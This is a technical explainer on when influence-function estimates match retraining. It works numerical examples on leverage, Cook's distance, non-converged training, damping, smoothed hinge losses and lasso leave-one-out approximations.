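A line through the origin, fitted to the points (1, 1), (1, 1), (1, 1) and (3, 0), has one parameter, its slope. The sum of x² is 12 and the sum of xy is 3, so the fitted slope is 0.25. The last point lies far to the right of the others and well below the line from the origin through them.

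| Deleted point | Residual | Leverage | True change in slope | Influence estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | −0.75 | 0.75 | +0.75 | +0.1875 |
| One of the three at (1, 1) | 0.75 | 0.083 | −0.0682 | −0.0625 |

All four residuals have the same size, so the residuals alone give no reason to suspect the last point. Deleting it changes the slope from 0.25 to 1, and the line then passes exactly through the three remaining points. The influence estimate is largest for this point but is only a quarter of the true effect. Deleting the outlier has 11 times the effect of deleting any one of the other points, but the ratio of the estimates is only 3.

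The straight-line approximation of the test loss adds a second error. Suppose the test example is also at (1, 1), so the test loss is ½(1 − slope)². At a slope of 0.25 the loss is 0.281, and its derivative is −0.75. For the deletion of (3, 0), we can combine either version of the slope change with either version of the test loss:

| | Test loss as a straight line | True test loss |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated slope change (0.1875) | −0.141 | −0.123 |
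| Exact slope change (0.75) | −0.5625 | −0.281 |

The influence estimate of the change in loss is −0.141, half the −0.281 that retraining gives. The estimated slope change is only a quarter of the true one, but the straight-line approximation exaggerates how far the loss falls, so the two errors partly cancel. Fixing either error alone would make the estimate worse. With the exact slope change, the straight-line approximation gives a fall of 0.5625, which is impossible because the loss started at 0.281 and can't go below zero.

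When deletion raises the test loss, the errors add up instead. The squared loss curves upward, so its tangent lies below it and understates every rise. The missing leverage factor makes the estimate smaller still. Deleting one of the points at (1, 1) raises the test loss by 0.0535, but the estimate is 0.0469, which is 12 percent too small, compared with 8 percent for the slope. In linear regression, a positive influence estimate is therefore always smaller than the true rise in test loss. A negative estimate can err either way. It was too small for the outlier here, but too large for the 6 in the toy case.

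The shortfall is even larger for an example's influence on its own loss, which Koh and Liang used to find wrong labels in their spam filter. Deleting (3, 0) changes the line's prediction at that point from 0.75 to 3 and raises the loss there by 4.22. The influence estimate is e²h, or 0.42, a tenth of the true rise. Ranking the points by this estimate would still put the outlier first here, since the estimate for each of the others is only 0.047.

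### Cook's distance

Cook wanted a single number for how much an observation matters to the whole fit. Cook's distance takes the exact parameter change Δ and measures it against the uncertainty in the parameters:

D = ΔᵀXᵀXΔ / (ps²),

where p is the number of parameters and s² is the estimated variance of the noise, the sum of the squared residuals divided by n − p. A change counts for more in a direction in which the data determine the parameters precisely. To interpret D, Cook compares it with the F-distribution that statisticians use to draw confidence regions around a fit. If D equals the distribution's 50 percent point, deleting the observation moves the parameters to the edge of their 50 percent confidence region, which Cook thought might be cause for concern. For an uncomplicated analysis, each deletion should stay well inside something like the 10 percent region.

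For the outlier in the four-point example, D is 9, which puts the new slope at the edge of the 94 percent region. If we calculate D from the influence estimate instead, it is 0.56, which puts the estimated slope at the edge of the 49 percent region.

Substituting the deletion formula splits the distance into two familiar parts:

D = (t²/p) · h/(1 − h).

Here t = e/(s√(1 − h)) is the studentized residual, the residual divided by its own standard error. It measures how badly the observation fits the model, while h/(1 − h) measures how sensitive the fit is to an outlying value at that position. An observation needs some of both to affect the fit. In one of Cook's two real examples, a set of 13 observations published by Hald, observation 10 has a leverage of about 0.70, but it lies so close to the fitted surface that its D is only 0.02. The influence estimate would miss 70 percent of the effect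 of deleting it, but that effect is small.

Cook also imagines four points with different combinations of leverage and studentized residual. One has a leverage of 0.9 and an unremarkable studentized residual of 1. Another has a leverage of 0.25 and an alarmingly large studentized residual of 5.2. All four have the same Cook's distance, and in a model with three parameters and 27 observations, deleting any of them would move the fit to the edge of its 95 percent confidence region. The influence estimate would capture 10 percent of this change for the first of these points and 75 percent for the other.

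The same thing happens with real data. Cook's other example relates six economic variables to employment in each year from 1947 to 1962. By Cook's distance, 1951 is the most influential year and 1962 comes second. The figures in the paper are enough to work out each year's leverage, and what its distance would be if the influence estimate replaced the exact parameter change:

| Year | Leverage | Cook's distance | Distance from the influence estimate |
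|---|---|---|---|
| 1951 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.091 |
| 1962 | 0.69 | 0.47 | 0.045 |
| 1950 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.096 |
| 1956 | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.104 |

The estimate would have ranked 1956 first, 1951 third and 1962 sixth. It therefore gets the order of the effects wrong as well as their sizes, because leverage varies and the estimate understates the effects of high-leverage examples the most. Cook devised the diagnostic to find observations that control a fit without necessarily having large residuals, and the influence estimate errs most for those observations.

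### How high leverage gets

The leverages in a training set of n examples add up to the number of parameters, p, so the average leverage is p/n. The regression on the employment data has 7 parameters (including the intercept) and 16 years, so the average leverage is 0.44, and the estimate misses almost half of the parameter change for a typical year. A linear regression on the 784 pixels of 55,000 handwritten digits would have an average leverage of about 0.014, which is negligible. Rubinstein and Hopkins note that influence functions often underestimate the effects of removal, especially when the model has many parameters relative to its data. In linear regression, this happens because the average leverage approaches 1 as p approaches n, even if there are no outliers.

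Individual examples can have very high leverage even when the average is low. Suppose a dataset of hospital patients has a feature that marks children, and only one patient is a child. Least squares can set that feature's coefficient to fit the child perfectly, so the child's residual is 0 and its leverage is 1. The influence estimate for deleting the child is exactly 0, because the gradient of the loss on a perfectly fitted example is zero. But without the child, the remaining data can't determine that coefficient. Cook warns about this case, in which the exact formula divides by zero.

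Koh and Liang's model of hospital readmissions, a logistic regression, had four children in its training data. In an ordinary linear regression with a feature marking children, each of the four would have a leverage of at least a quarter, so the estimate would capture at most three quarters of the parameter change from deleting any one of them. It would still be likely to pick them out, as it did for Koh and Liang. But people often hope to use influence estimates to find small groups of unusual examples, and being unusual tends to give these examples high leverage as well as making them interesting.

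### Pregibon's version for logistic regression

Logistic regression has no exact deletion formula, because the curvature of its loss changes with the parameters. In *Logistic Regression Diagnostics*, Pregibon (1981) found that logistic regression fits are extremely sensitive to outlying responses and extreme inputs, and extended this kind of analysis to them. The diagnostics take little extra computation because they use quantities that the fitting program has already computed.

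Rubinstein and Hopkins trace the use of a single Newton step for deletion to this paper. The step fits a quadratic curve to the loss on the remaining examples, starting from the full fit, and jumps to its minimum. For logistic regression with labels of 0 and 1, the predicted change is

−(XᵀWX)⁻¹xe / (1 − h),

where e is the label minus the predicted probability q, and W is a diagonal matrix with the value w = q(1 − q) for each example. The leverage is now h = w · xᵀ(XᵀWX)⁻¹x, so it depends on the model's predictions as well as the inputs. The influence estimate is again the same expression without the 1/(1 − h). Koh and Liang describe their formula as a single Newton step too, but they use the Hessian of the full training set, which is how the factor disappears. In linear regression the loss really is quadratic, so one Newton step without the deleted example lands exactly on the new minimiser.

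Including the factor would take far more computation in a neural network than in Cook's and Pregibon's models. In a regression with a few dozen parameters, one matrix inverse gives the leverage of every example. In a neural network, computing the counterpart of h takes a separate inverse-Hessian-vector product for every training example, which Koh and Liang's shortcut avoids. Rubinstein and Hopkins say Newton steps are rare in large models for a similar reason, because each deletion needs an updated inverse Hessian.

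## What must be true for the estimate to be valid?

In linear regression, the loss is quadratic, so the influence estimate of the change in the parameters is wrong only by the missing leverage factor. Other models can introduce further errors. Koh and Liang assume that training has reached an exact minimiser, that the loss is twice differentiable and strictly convex with a positive definite Hessian, and that deleting one example is a small change. Even without convexity, the formula correctly follows a nearby stationary point, where the gradient is zero, if the Hessian at the trained parameters is invertible. But retraining may then end somewhere else.

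| Assumption | Where the derivation uses it | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact minimiser | Step 3 sets the gradient of the average loss to zero | Part of the change comes from unfinished training |
| Two derivatives | Step 2 replaces the change in the gradient with H times the change in the parameters | H doesn't exist, or differs from one side to the other |
| Strict convexity, positive definite Hessian | Step 2 expands around θ̂, as if the new minimiser were close by, and step 3 inverts H | The minimiser jumps, or H has no inverse |
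| Small change | Step 4 drops higher powers of ε, and step 5 sets ε to −1/n | The formula extrapolates too far |

### An exact minimiser

Training can fail to reach the minimum even after many steps. The image classifier in Koh and Liang's experiments had only 2,616 parameters, but it had not converged after 500,000 training steps. Another 500,000 steps lowered its training loss from 0.14 to 0.12.

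Longer training doesn't always shrink the gradient. *Reevaluating Theoretical Analysis Methods for Optimization in Deep Learning* (2024) found that, with a good optimiser, the gradient shrank for an image classifier trained on the CIFAR-10 dataset and for the language model BERT. It hardly shrank for GPT-2, and it grew for a classifier trained on the larger ImageNet dataset, although the loss kept improving in both cases. In one training run of a language model with 120 million parameters, the size of the gradient more than doubled towards the end. *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training* (2025) attributes this to an interaction between weight decay (which shrinks the parameters a little at each step), normalisation layers and the schedule of step sizes.

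Koh and Liang argue in an appendix that the estimate is still informative in such cases. Let θ̃ be the parameters at which training stopped, and let g be the gradient of the average loss there. Suppose we give the example z an extra weight ε and take one Newton step from θ̃. The parameters then change by

−[H + ε∇²L(z, θ̃)]⁻¹ [g + ε∇L(z, θ̃)].

If we ignore terms in εg, ε² and higher powers, this becomes

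−H⁻¹g − εH⁻¹∇L(z, θ̃).

The first term is a shift that finishes the training, and it is the same for every example. The second is the usual influence term. By this argument, the estimate omits the first term but still gets the differences between examples right.

That shift can be much larger than the effect of any one example. For a model with one parameter, a curvature of 1 and a leftover gradient of 0.1, the shift is −0.1. If the dataset has 10,000 examples, removing one with a gradient of 0.2 has an estimated effect of 0.00002, which is 5,000 times smaller. Retraining to the minimum adds the same shift to every measured change, so the shift doesn't affect the Pearson or Spearman correlation between the estimated and measured changes.

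The argument also drops a term that can matter. To first order in ε, the Newton step is

−H⁻¹g − εH⁻¹[∇L(z, θ̃) − ∇²L(z, θ̃) H⁻¹g].

The last part of the bracket comes from the terms in εg. It differs from one example to another and, like the influence term, is proportional to ε, so it is negligible only if g is small enough. In the model above, suppose the loss on z has a gradient of 0.2 and a curvature of 3. The bracket is then 0.2 − 3 × 0.1 = −0.1. The influence estimate uses 0.2 instead, so it has the wrong sign and twice the correct magnitude.

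This happens because the influence estimate uses the gradient at the point where training stopped. The minimum lies 0.1 to the left of that point, and over that distance the gradient of the loss on z changes from 0.2 to −0.1. The dropped term generally differs between examples, so the appendix's argument is sound only close to a minimum, where Koh and Liang say it applies. If every example had the same curvature as the average loss, the dropped term would be the same for all of them and could be included in the common shift.

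### Two derivatives

Step 2 of the derivation requires the gradient to be differentiable at θ̂, not just continuous. Suppose the average loss is ½θ² to the left of zero and 5θ² to the right. Its gradient is continuous but has no derivative at the minimum, because the curvature is 1 on the left and 10 on the right.

If an example's loss has a slope of 1 at the minimiser, increasing the example's weight by 0.01 moves the minimiser 0.01 to the left, but decreasing it by the same amount moves the minimiser only 0.001 to the right. No single value of H gives both results. The value that is correct for upweighting the example is ten times too small for deleting it.

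Losses with corners cause more trouble because the gradient itself jumps at each corner. Koh and Liang built their image classifier from tanh units, which are smooth and so avoid the corners found in many other networks.

### An invertible Hessian

The formula needs a positive definite Hessian, which strict convexity does not guarantee, although Koh and Liang treat the two as the same condition. For example, R(θ) = θ⁴ is strictly convex, but its curvature is zero at the minimiser, θ = 0, so the formula would divide by zero.

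If we add a small perturbation εθ to the loss θ⁴, the minimiser moves from 0 to −(ε/4)^(1/3). This has no derivative at ε = 0, so a better formula couldn't supply one. For ε = 0.001, the minimiser moves by 0.063. For ε = 0.000001, it moves by 0.0063, so a perturbation a thousand times smaller still has a tenth of the effect. The ratio of the movement to ε rises from 63 to 6,300 and grows without limit as ε shrinks. When the loss is this flat around its minimum, one example among a million can move the minimiser far more than its share of the data suggests.

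Strong convexity, which Bae and colleagues assume in their derivation, rules this out. An L2 penalty, which adds a multiple of the sum of the squared parameters to the loss, is a common way to get it. The penalty raises every eigenvalue of the Hessian by the same amount, so it makes any convex loss strongly convex. Koh and Liang's logistic regression on handwritten digits included an L2 penalty.

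A loss can also be completely flat in some direction. The function

R(θ₁, θ₂) = ½(θ₁ + θ₂ − 1)²

is zero at every point on the line θ₁ + θ₂ = 1. Its Hessian is [[1, 1], [1, 1]], which has an eigenvalue of 2 along the direction (1, 1) and an eigenvalue of 0 along the line. It therefore has no inverse. For quadratic losses, as Bae and colleagues note, gradient descent ends at the minimiser closest to its starting point. From (0, 0) it reaches (0.5, 0.5), and from (2, 0) it reaches (1.5, −0.5). The data alone don't determine the trained model, even before anyone deletes an example.

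The gradient of the deleted example determines whether the remaining loss has a minimiser. Suppose the example contributes 0.1(θ₁ + θ₂) to the average loss. Removing it moves the line of minimisers to θ₁ + θ₂ = 1.1, and the shortest step to the new line is (0.05, 0.05). The pseudoinverse of H, which inverts the nonzero eigenvalues and keeps the others at zero, gives exactly this step. But if the example contributes 0.1(θ₁ − θ₂), the remaining loss keeps falling as θ₁ increases and θ₂ decreases, so it has no minimiser.

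Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove a version of this for stochastic gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks, which uses a random batch of examples for each step. They show that when training converges to a local minimum, even one with flat directions, the response of the trained parameters to a small change in one example's weight approaches the pseudoinverse formula plus a part along the flat directions that the formula can't determine. Their conditions include step sizes that shrink at a suitable rate, fast enough convergence, and nonzero eigenvalues that are bounded away from zero. They also require that the example's gradient has no component in a flat direction. This holds automatically when the flatness comes from a symmetry of the model. For example, if a model outputs θ₁θ₂x, multiplying θ₁ and dividing θ₂ by the same factor leaves every prediction unchanged, so the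 loss on every example is flat in the same direction.

For generalised linear models, such as linear and logistic regression, the undetermined part is zero. Mlodozeniec and colleagues also tested a small neural network on a dataset about concrete. Late in training, the formula's predictions correlated at about 0.9 with those from differentiating through the whole training run. The gradient of the network's test output had almost no component in the flat directions, so the undetermined part barely affected the predictions. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one small regression task.

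### A nearby minimum and the one that training finds

Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023) derive the formula from weak assumptions in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*. Their Theorem 1 assumes that the gradient is continuously differentiable, and it applies at any parameters θ₀ where the Hessian is non-singular (has no zero eigenvalues). For every small enough ε, there is then exactly one point Θ(ε) near θ₀ where the gradient of the reweighted loss equals the gradient of the original loss at θ₀. The derivative of Θ at ε = 0 is −H⁻¹∇L(z, θ₀), as in Koh and Liang's formula.

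If θ₀ is a stationary point of the original loss, then Θ(ε) is a stationary point of the reweighted loss. If θ₀ is a local minimum, then Θ(ε) is also a local minimum for small enough ε. The proof applies the implicit function theorem to the gradient at θ₀, so the shape of the loss elsewhere doesn't matter. Strict convexity with a positive definite Hessian is sufficient, but stronger than this local result requires, because it restricts the loss everywhere.

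Mlodozeniec and colleagues call it a "prevalent misconception" that influence functions apply only to convex losses. They suggest that a strict local minimum is enough, but this condition is slightly too weak. For example, θ⁴ has a strict local minimum at zero, but its second derivative there is also zero, so the Hessian can't be inverted. One of their lemmas has the same gap, because it infers from strict convexity that the minimiser moves smoothly.

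Theorem 1 also gives the estimate an exact meaning when training has stopped early. In the earlier example with a leftover gradient of 0.1, the estimate describes how far the parameters must move for the gradient to equal 0.1 again after the reweighting. Hardly anyone wants to know this, because common stopping rules depend on the number of steps or the loss on held-out data, not on reaching a particular gradient.

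Convexity is what connects the formula to retraining. If there is only one minimum, then any training that converges must end there. To see what happens without it, take

R(θ) = (θ² − 1)² + 0.01θ.

This curve has two valleys, near −1 and +1. The small tilt makes the left valley deeper, so the global minimiser is −1.00125. If one example contributes 0.02θ to the average loss, removing it reverses the tilt and moves the global minimiser to +1.00125, a distance of about 2. The curvature at the trained parameters is about 8, so the formula predicts a move of 0.02/8 = 0.0025.

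The prediction is wrong by a factor of 800 for the global minimiser, but it is correct for the minimum in the left valley, which moves from −1.00125 to −0.99875. If we reduce the example's weight gradually, the global minimiser also follows the formula at first. It jumps to the other valley when half the weight is gone, which a derivative taken at full weight can't capture.

The result of retraining depends on where it starts. Warm-start retraining, which continues from the trained parameters, stays in the left valley and agrees with the formula. Cold-start retraining restarts from the original initial parameters. With small steps, gradient descent from a starting point between −0.0025 and 0.0025 goes left with the example and right without it. From any other starting point, it enters the same valley both times (or stays balanced on the ridge between the valleys), and within each valley the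 minima with and without the example are 0.0025 apart. The formula can therefore agree with retraining even though the loss has more than one minimum.

No theorem guarantees that this will happen in a neural network. Schioppa and colleagues stress that their result ignores the training path, so retraining from scratch may not arrive at the nearby stationary point. (They also found that paths which start together can drift apart after a small reweighting.)

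The Hessian can be non-singular at a stationary point that isn't a minimum. Suppose that, in some direction, the average loss is −0.05θ² around the trained parameters at θ = 0. The curvature is −0.1, so θ = 0 is a maximum in that direction. Removing an example that contributes 0.01θ to the average loss moves the maximum to θ = −0.1, as the formula predicts. But gradient descent from θ = 0 would increase θ, moving away from that point. Mlodozeniec and colleagues likewise expect the response to diverge if training converges to a saddle point, which curves upward in some directions and downward in others.

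### A small change

Theorem 1 holds for a small enough ε, but it gives no bound on how small ε must be. Deleting a training example requires ε = −1/n, which may be outside the range where the theorem holds, even if the dataset is large.

The estimate might not be valid in one case from Koh and Liang's hospital data. Four children remained in the training set, three of whom had returned to hospital. A simplified logistic regression with no penalty and a single parameter, fitted to these four children, has its minimum at log 3, or about 1.10, which gives every child a 75 percent probability of returning. The loss is smooth and strictly convex, and its curvature at the minimum is positive.

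If we delete the child who didn't return, all the remaining children did. A larger parameter then always lowers the loss, so there is no longer a minimiser and the fitted probability approaches 100 percent. The influence estimate predicts that the parameter will rise by exactly 1, to 2.10, or a probability of 89 percent. If the model had a separate coefficient for children, adding thousands of adults wouldn't help, because their data wouldn't limit that coefficient. An L2 penalty would help, because it guarantees a finite minimiser, but the formula could still be far off.

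### Damping

Koh and Liang's main fix for non-convex models is to replace the loss around θ̃ with a convex quadratic function. If H has negative eigenvalues, they add damping, which replaces H with H + λI, where I is the identity matrix. This raises every eigenvalue by a constant λ and leaves the rest of the calculation unchanged. They used λ = 0.01 for the image classifier that had not converged.

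The quadratic has a single minimum, so the repair restores convexity by ignoring any other valleys. In the example with two valleys, the quadratic would describe only the left one. It also gives every training example the same curvature, taken from the average loss, so it can't capture the differences in curvature that affected the argument about unfinished training.

Damping pulls the parameters towards their trained values. Koh and Liang describe it as corresponding to L2 regularisation, but an ordinary L2 penalty pulls the parameters towards zero. Bae and colleagues show that damping is equivalent to adding (λ/2)‖θ − θ̂‖² to the training objective after the deletion. The damped formula therefore estimates how the parameters would respond if moving away from the trained model were penalised, which affects any comparison with retraining.

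We can calculate the resulting bias for each eigenvector of H separately. Along an eigenvector with curvature μ, the exact formula multiplies the components of the test and training gradients and divides by μ. With damping, it divides by μ + λ instead. Damping therefore multiplies the contribution of that direction by

μ/(μ + λ).

For λ = 0.01, this gives:

| Curvature μ | Share of the contribution that remains |
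|---|---|
| 1 | 99% |
| 0.1 | 91% |
| 0.01 | 50% |
| 0.001 | 9% |
| 0.0001 | 1% |

Damping shrinks the contributions from flat directions most, so it can change the sign of an estimate as well as its size. Suppose the product of the two gradients' components is 1 in a direction with curvature 1, and −0.001 in a direction with curvature 0.0001. Without damping, the contributions are 1 and −10, which add up to −9, so the training example appears harmful. With λ = 0.01, they are 0.99 and −0.10, which add up to 0.89, so the same example appears helpful.

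Removing the damping doesn't necessarily make the estimate more accurate. Dividing a small gradient by a curvature of 0.0001 gives a predicted move 10,000 times as large, and the loss may not stay quadratic over that distance. But the flat directions contain useful information. Wang and colleagues found that discarding them lowered the quality of the attributions, in an experiment that used a damping of only 0.0001 so that the effect of these directions would be visible. The derivation gives no value for the damping λ, and *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* treats it as a setting for the user to choose.

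*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) offers another interpretation of damping. It replaces the single trained model with a probability distribution over parameters, concentrated near the trained ones. The leading term of the influence under this distribution is the damped formula, with λ measuring how tightly the distribution is concentrated. This result relies on an approximation that is invalid for neural networks, according to the paper, so it helps explain what damping means but doesn't show that the damped estimate is accurate.

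Damping works badly when the Hessian has large negative eigenvalues. In the ResNet image classifier that Schioppa and colleagues trained, the smallest eigenvalue was about −5, while the regularisation was on the order of 0.0001. Adding 0.0001 to −5 barely changes the curvature, so that eigenvalue's contribution to the influence estimate still has the wrong sign. The damping term λ has to be above 5 to make every eigenvalue positive.

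A value just above 5 would make the estimate worse, because the direction in which the original loss curves downward most steeply would dominate it. With λ = 5.01, the direction with a curvature of −5 ends up with a curvature of 0.01, so the formula multiplies gradients along it by 100, compared with about 0.17 along a direction with an original curvature of 1. A much larger value, such as λ = 50, avoids this but multiplies gradients by almost the same amount along all directions with curvatures between −5 and 1. Within that range, the result is close to a scaled dot product of the two gradients and contains hardly any information about curvature.

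The Gauss-Newton matrix avoids the problem because it has no negative eigenvalues. Schioppa and colleagues instead suggest freezing the directions with zero curvature and applying Theorem 1 to the others. The result is exact for a model that can't move in the frozen directions. In practice, their Arnoldi method also freezes many directions in which the loss has some curvature. It keeps the eigenvalues with the largest absolute values, which can include negative ones as low as −5. If it keeps negative ones, the formula follows a saddle point, and there is no reason to expect training to approach it.

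## What happens when the loss has corners?

At a corner, the slope of the loss jumps, so the second derivatives that the influence estimate requires don't exist there. Koh and Liang got accurate estimates for one model with such a loss by replacing the corner with a smooth curve when they calculated influence. The user has to choose the amount of smoothing, and there is much less evidence that the method works for neural networks, whose corners lie inside the model.

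### The hinge loss

A linear support vector machine sorts examples into two classes by the sign of wᵀx, where w is the vector of parameters. If an example has the label y, either 1 or −1, its margin is s = y·wᵀx, which is positive when the classifier is right. Training minimises a penalty on the size of w plus the average hinge loss,

max(0, 1 − s).

The hinge loss is zero for margins of 1 or more. Below 1, it is a straight line with slope −1. Its second derivative is therefore zero on both sides of the corner and doesn't exist at the corner.

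Two training examples with margins of 0.99 and 0.2 both have a hinge loss with a slope of −1 and a second derivative of zero, so these derivatives don't distinguish them. But the first example stops contributing to the gradient once its margin has grown by 0.01, while the second contributes until its margin has grown by 0.8. A quadratic approximation built from these derivatives is a straight line that continues past the corner.

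Corners also make the Hessian inaccurate. When we delete an example and the parameters move, other examples cross the corner, and their gradients change in a way that opposes further movement. The Hessian omits this change because it contains only the curvature of the penalty, so the estimated effects are too large.

### Koh and Liang's experiment

Koh and Liang trained a linear support vector machine to tell handwritten 1s from 7s, using the penalty 0.005‖w‖². They set the derivatives at the corner to zero and applied the ordinary formula. The Hessian is then 0.01 times the identity matrix, so its inverse simply multiplies every gradient by 100. For a test image and a training image that both have margins below 1, the estimate is

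(100/n) · y′y · x′ᵀx,

apart from terms that come from the penalty. This is a scaled measure of how similar the two images are, and it contains no information about the rest of the training data.

To test the estimates, they picked a random test image that the model had misclassified, removed the 100 most influential training images one at a time, and retrained after each removal. The raw formula overestimated the changes considerably. They then replaced the hinge loss with

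SmoothHinge(s, t) = t · log(1 + exp((1 − s)/t)),

which approaches the hinge loss as t goes to zero. The gap between the two curves is widest at the corner, where it is about 0.07 for t = 0.1 and 0.0007 for t = 0.001. They made this change only in the influence calculation and kept the weights that the original loss had produced.

The Pearson correlation between the estimates and the results of retraining was 0.95 at t = 0.001 and 0.91 at t = 0.1. It stayed high over a wide range of t but fell when t was too large. Other test images gave similar results. The retraining used the original hinge loss, so derivatives of the smooth loss predicted changes in a model trained on a loss with corners. However, the test covered only one simple model and the training images with the largest influence.

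### Ten examples at a corner

A model with one parameter, w, shows what smoothing does. We minimise 0.25w² plus the average hinge loss of ten examples, all with the label 1. Nine have the input x = 1, and the tenth has x = 0.5.

The slope of this objective is −0.45 just below w = 1 and +0.45 just above it, so the minimiser is w = 1. This puts the first nine examples exactly on the corner. If we delete the tenth and leave the weights of the others unchanged, the two slopes become −0.4 and +0.5. The minimiser is still w = 1, so the true change is zero.

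For the raw formula, the gradient of the loss on the tenth example is −0.5 and the Hessian is 0.5, which comes entirely from the penalty. The predicted change is (1/10) × (1/0.5) × (−0.5) = −0.1. (Koh and Liang count the penalty as part of each example's loss. Here that would add 0.5 to the gradient and make the raw prediction zero by coincidence.)

With SmoothHinge, an example on the corner has a curvature of 1/(4t). For t = 0.1 this is 2.5, so the nine examples together add 2.25 to the Hessian. The last column of the table repeats the calculation for a training run that stopped slightly short of the minimiser.

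| Loss used for influence | Hessian at w = 1 | Predicted change at w = 1 | Predicted change at w = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | 0.5 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| SmoothHinge, t = 1 | 0.73 | −0.043 | −0.043 |
| SmoothHinge, t = 0.1 | 2.75 | −0.018 | −0.018 |
| SmoothHinge, t = 0.001 | 225.5 | −0.0002 | −0.092 |

At the exact minimiser, a smaller t gives a better estimate. But if training stops at w = 0.99, the smallest t does almost as badly as no smoothing. The nine examples are 0.01 away from the corner, which is ten times the smallest t, and at that distance the smoothed curve is nearly straight. A small t therefore works only if training ends with the examples no more than a few multiples of t from the corner.

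### Choosing t

A large t makes SmoothHinge a different loss from the hinge. If we train the ten-example model on SmoothHinge with t = 0.1 and then delete the tenth example, the minimiser moves by −0.018, so the estimate is accurate for the smoothed model. The error comes from the difference between that model and the original one.

A small t makes the Hessian badly conditioned. Suppose the ten-example model had a second parameter with the same penalty, and every example's input for that parameter were zero. The curvature in that direction would be 0.5, so the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest would be 5.5 for t = 0.1 and 451 for t = 0.001. Conjugate gradients would then take more iterations, and the LiSSA recursion would need smaller steps.

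With a lot of data, t also determines how many examples contribute to the curvature. *Smoothed Hinge Loss and ℓ¹ Support Vector Machines* (2018) notes that the average of many hinge losses usually looks smooth, and that it approaches a twice-differentiable function if the data come from a smooth distribution. The Hessian of that function is hard to estimate because every term in the average has a second derivative that is zero or undefined. Smoothing each term makes an estimate possible.

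Suppose 1,000 examples have margins spread evenly between 0 and 2, and the only parameter is a constant that the model adds to every margin. Increasing it by 0.01 moves about five examples past the corner and changes the slope of the average loss by 0.005, so the effective curvature is 0.5. SmoothHinge with t = 0.1 gives this value. With t = 0.0001, the curvature depends on where the examples happen to fall. It is about 2.5 if one lies exactly on the corner, and about 0.001 if the corner is midway between two.

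The best t therefore depends on how many examples lie near the corner and how precisely training has converged. Koh and Liang give no rule for choosing t, and they checked their values by retraining, which the formula is meant to avoid. They later used t = 0.001 for a nonlinear support vector machine trained on different data to distinguish dogs from fish, but they report no retraining check for it.

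Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Approximate Leave-One-Out for Fast Parameter Tuning in High Dimensions*, remove the need to choose a smoothing width. They want to speed up leave-one-out cross-validation, which trains a model without each example in turn and averages the losses on the omitted examples. Their method smooths the loss, takes a Newton step without the deleted example, and then lets the width go to zero. The curvature at the corner goes to infinity, so the other examples at the corner become constraints, and the parameters can move only in directions that keep those examples' margins at 1.

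In the ten-example case there is only one direction, and moving along it would change the margins of the nine examples on the corner. The predicted change is therefore zero, which is correct. With two parameters, suppose one example with inputs (1, 0) lies on the corner and we delete another with inputs (0.5, 0.5) and a margin below 1. The raw formula predicts that both parameters change by the same amount, while the limiting formula predicts that only the second changes.

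This formula has no t, but it requires a list of the examples that lie exactly on the corner. Numerical solvers return margins such as 0.99998, so in practice the user has to choose a tolerance instead of t. In simulations with support vector machines by Wang, Zhou and colleagues, the approximation came close to exact leave-one-out cross-validation. But they compared averages over all the deletions, and errors on individual examples can cancel in an average.

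### Corners in the penalty

Corners can also come from the penalty. The lasso, a form of regression, adds λ times the sum of the parameters' absolute values to the loss. The absolute value has a corner at zero, which keeps many parameters at exactly zero, so the model uses only a subset of the inputs.

The usual approximation assumes that parameters at zero stay there when an example is deleted, and applies the formula to the rest. For a lasso with 800 examples and 800 inputs, Wang, Zhou and colleagues took 0.8 seconds to compute the fit and the approximation together, and 438 seconds for exact leave-one-out cross-validation. But the assumption can be wrong. Suppose nine examples have the value 3 and one has the value −7, with the loss ½(θ − z)² and the penalty 2.5|θ|. The mean is 2, too small to overcome the penalty, so the minimiser is θ = 0. If we delete the −7 and keep the weights of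 the other examples, the minimiser moves to 0.222, but the approximation predicts no change.

Wilson, Kasy and Mackey (2020), in *Approximate Cross-validation*, approximate only the loss by a quadratic and keep the penalty exact. They call the result a proximal Newton step. In this example the loss is already quadratic, so the step gives exactly 0.222. A version that needs less computation uses the Hessian of all ten examples, as Koh and Liang's formula does, and gives 0.2. The two results differ by the factor of 1 − h from linear regression, where h is the leverage of each example, here 0.1.

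Wilson and colleagues prove that the proximal method's error in the cross-validation score shrinks in proportion to 1/n² if the loss is smooth and the objective has enough curvature. They also construct datasets on which the older approximation has an error proportional to 1/n. For one of them, they use a lasso penalty with its corner rounded off. The second derivative then exists but still jumps, so removing the corner isn't always enough to reduce the older approximation's error to 1/n².

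They compared the methods on a logistic regression with a lasso penalty, 150 examples and 151 parameters. With a strong penalty, all the approximations closely matched exact cross-validation. As the penalty weakened, the older influence-based version became extremely inaccurate and would have led a user to choose the wrong penalty. The older Newton version's relative error passed 100 percent, while the proximal version stayed much closer. The proximal version requires more computation because it solves a small optimization problem with corners for each deletion. Koh and Liang's shortcut of one inverse-Hessian-vector product per test example doesn't work for this version, because the predicted change isn't proportional to the gradient of the deleted example.

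Newer evidence supports the simpler approximation. In *On the Accuracy of Approximate Leave-One-Out*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) ask why it often works well even though its assumption is generally false. They prove that when the number of inputs grows in proportion to the number of examples, the average error in the loss on the deleted example is at most on the order of 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors. An AI system found the proof, and the proof checker Lean verified the main theorem.

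The proof bounds the number of parameters that switch between zero and nonzero when one example is deleted. This number is at most on the order of √n, up to logarithmic factors, whereas the best earlier bound was on the order of n^(11/12). For 10,000 examples, the two bounds are 100 and about 4,600, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The parameters that switch were already close to the threshold, so each contributes little to the error.

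The theorem requires a smooth loss, normally distributed inputs and an L2 penalty alongside the lasso penalty, so it doesn't cover the plain lasso or the hinge loss. It also assumes an exact solution to the restricted problem for each deletion. The practical methods use a Newton step instead, which adds an error that the theorem doesn't account for.

### ReLU networks

Many neural networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which turn an input a into max(0, a). The graph of this function has a corner like the hinge loss, but faces the other way. Koh and Liang point out the similarity and suggest training a model with its corners, then replacing them with smooth versions to calculate influence. But they tested this replacement on a linear model, and their neural network used tanh units, which are already smooth.

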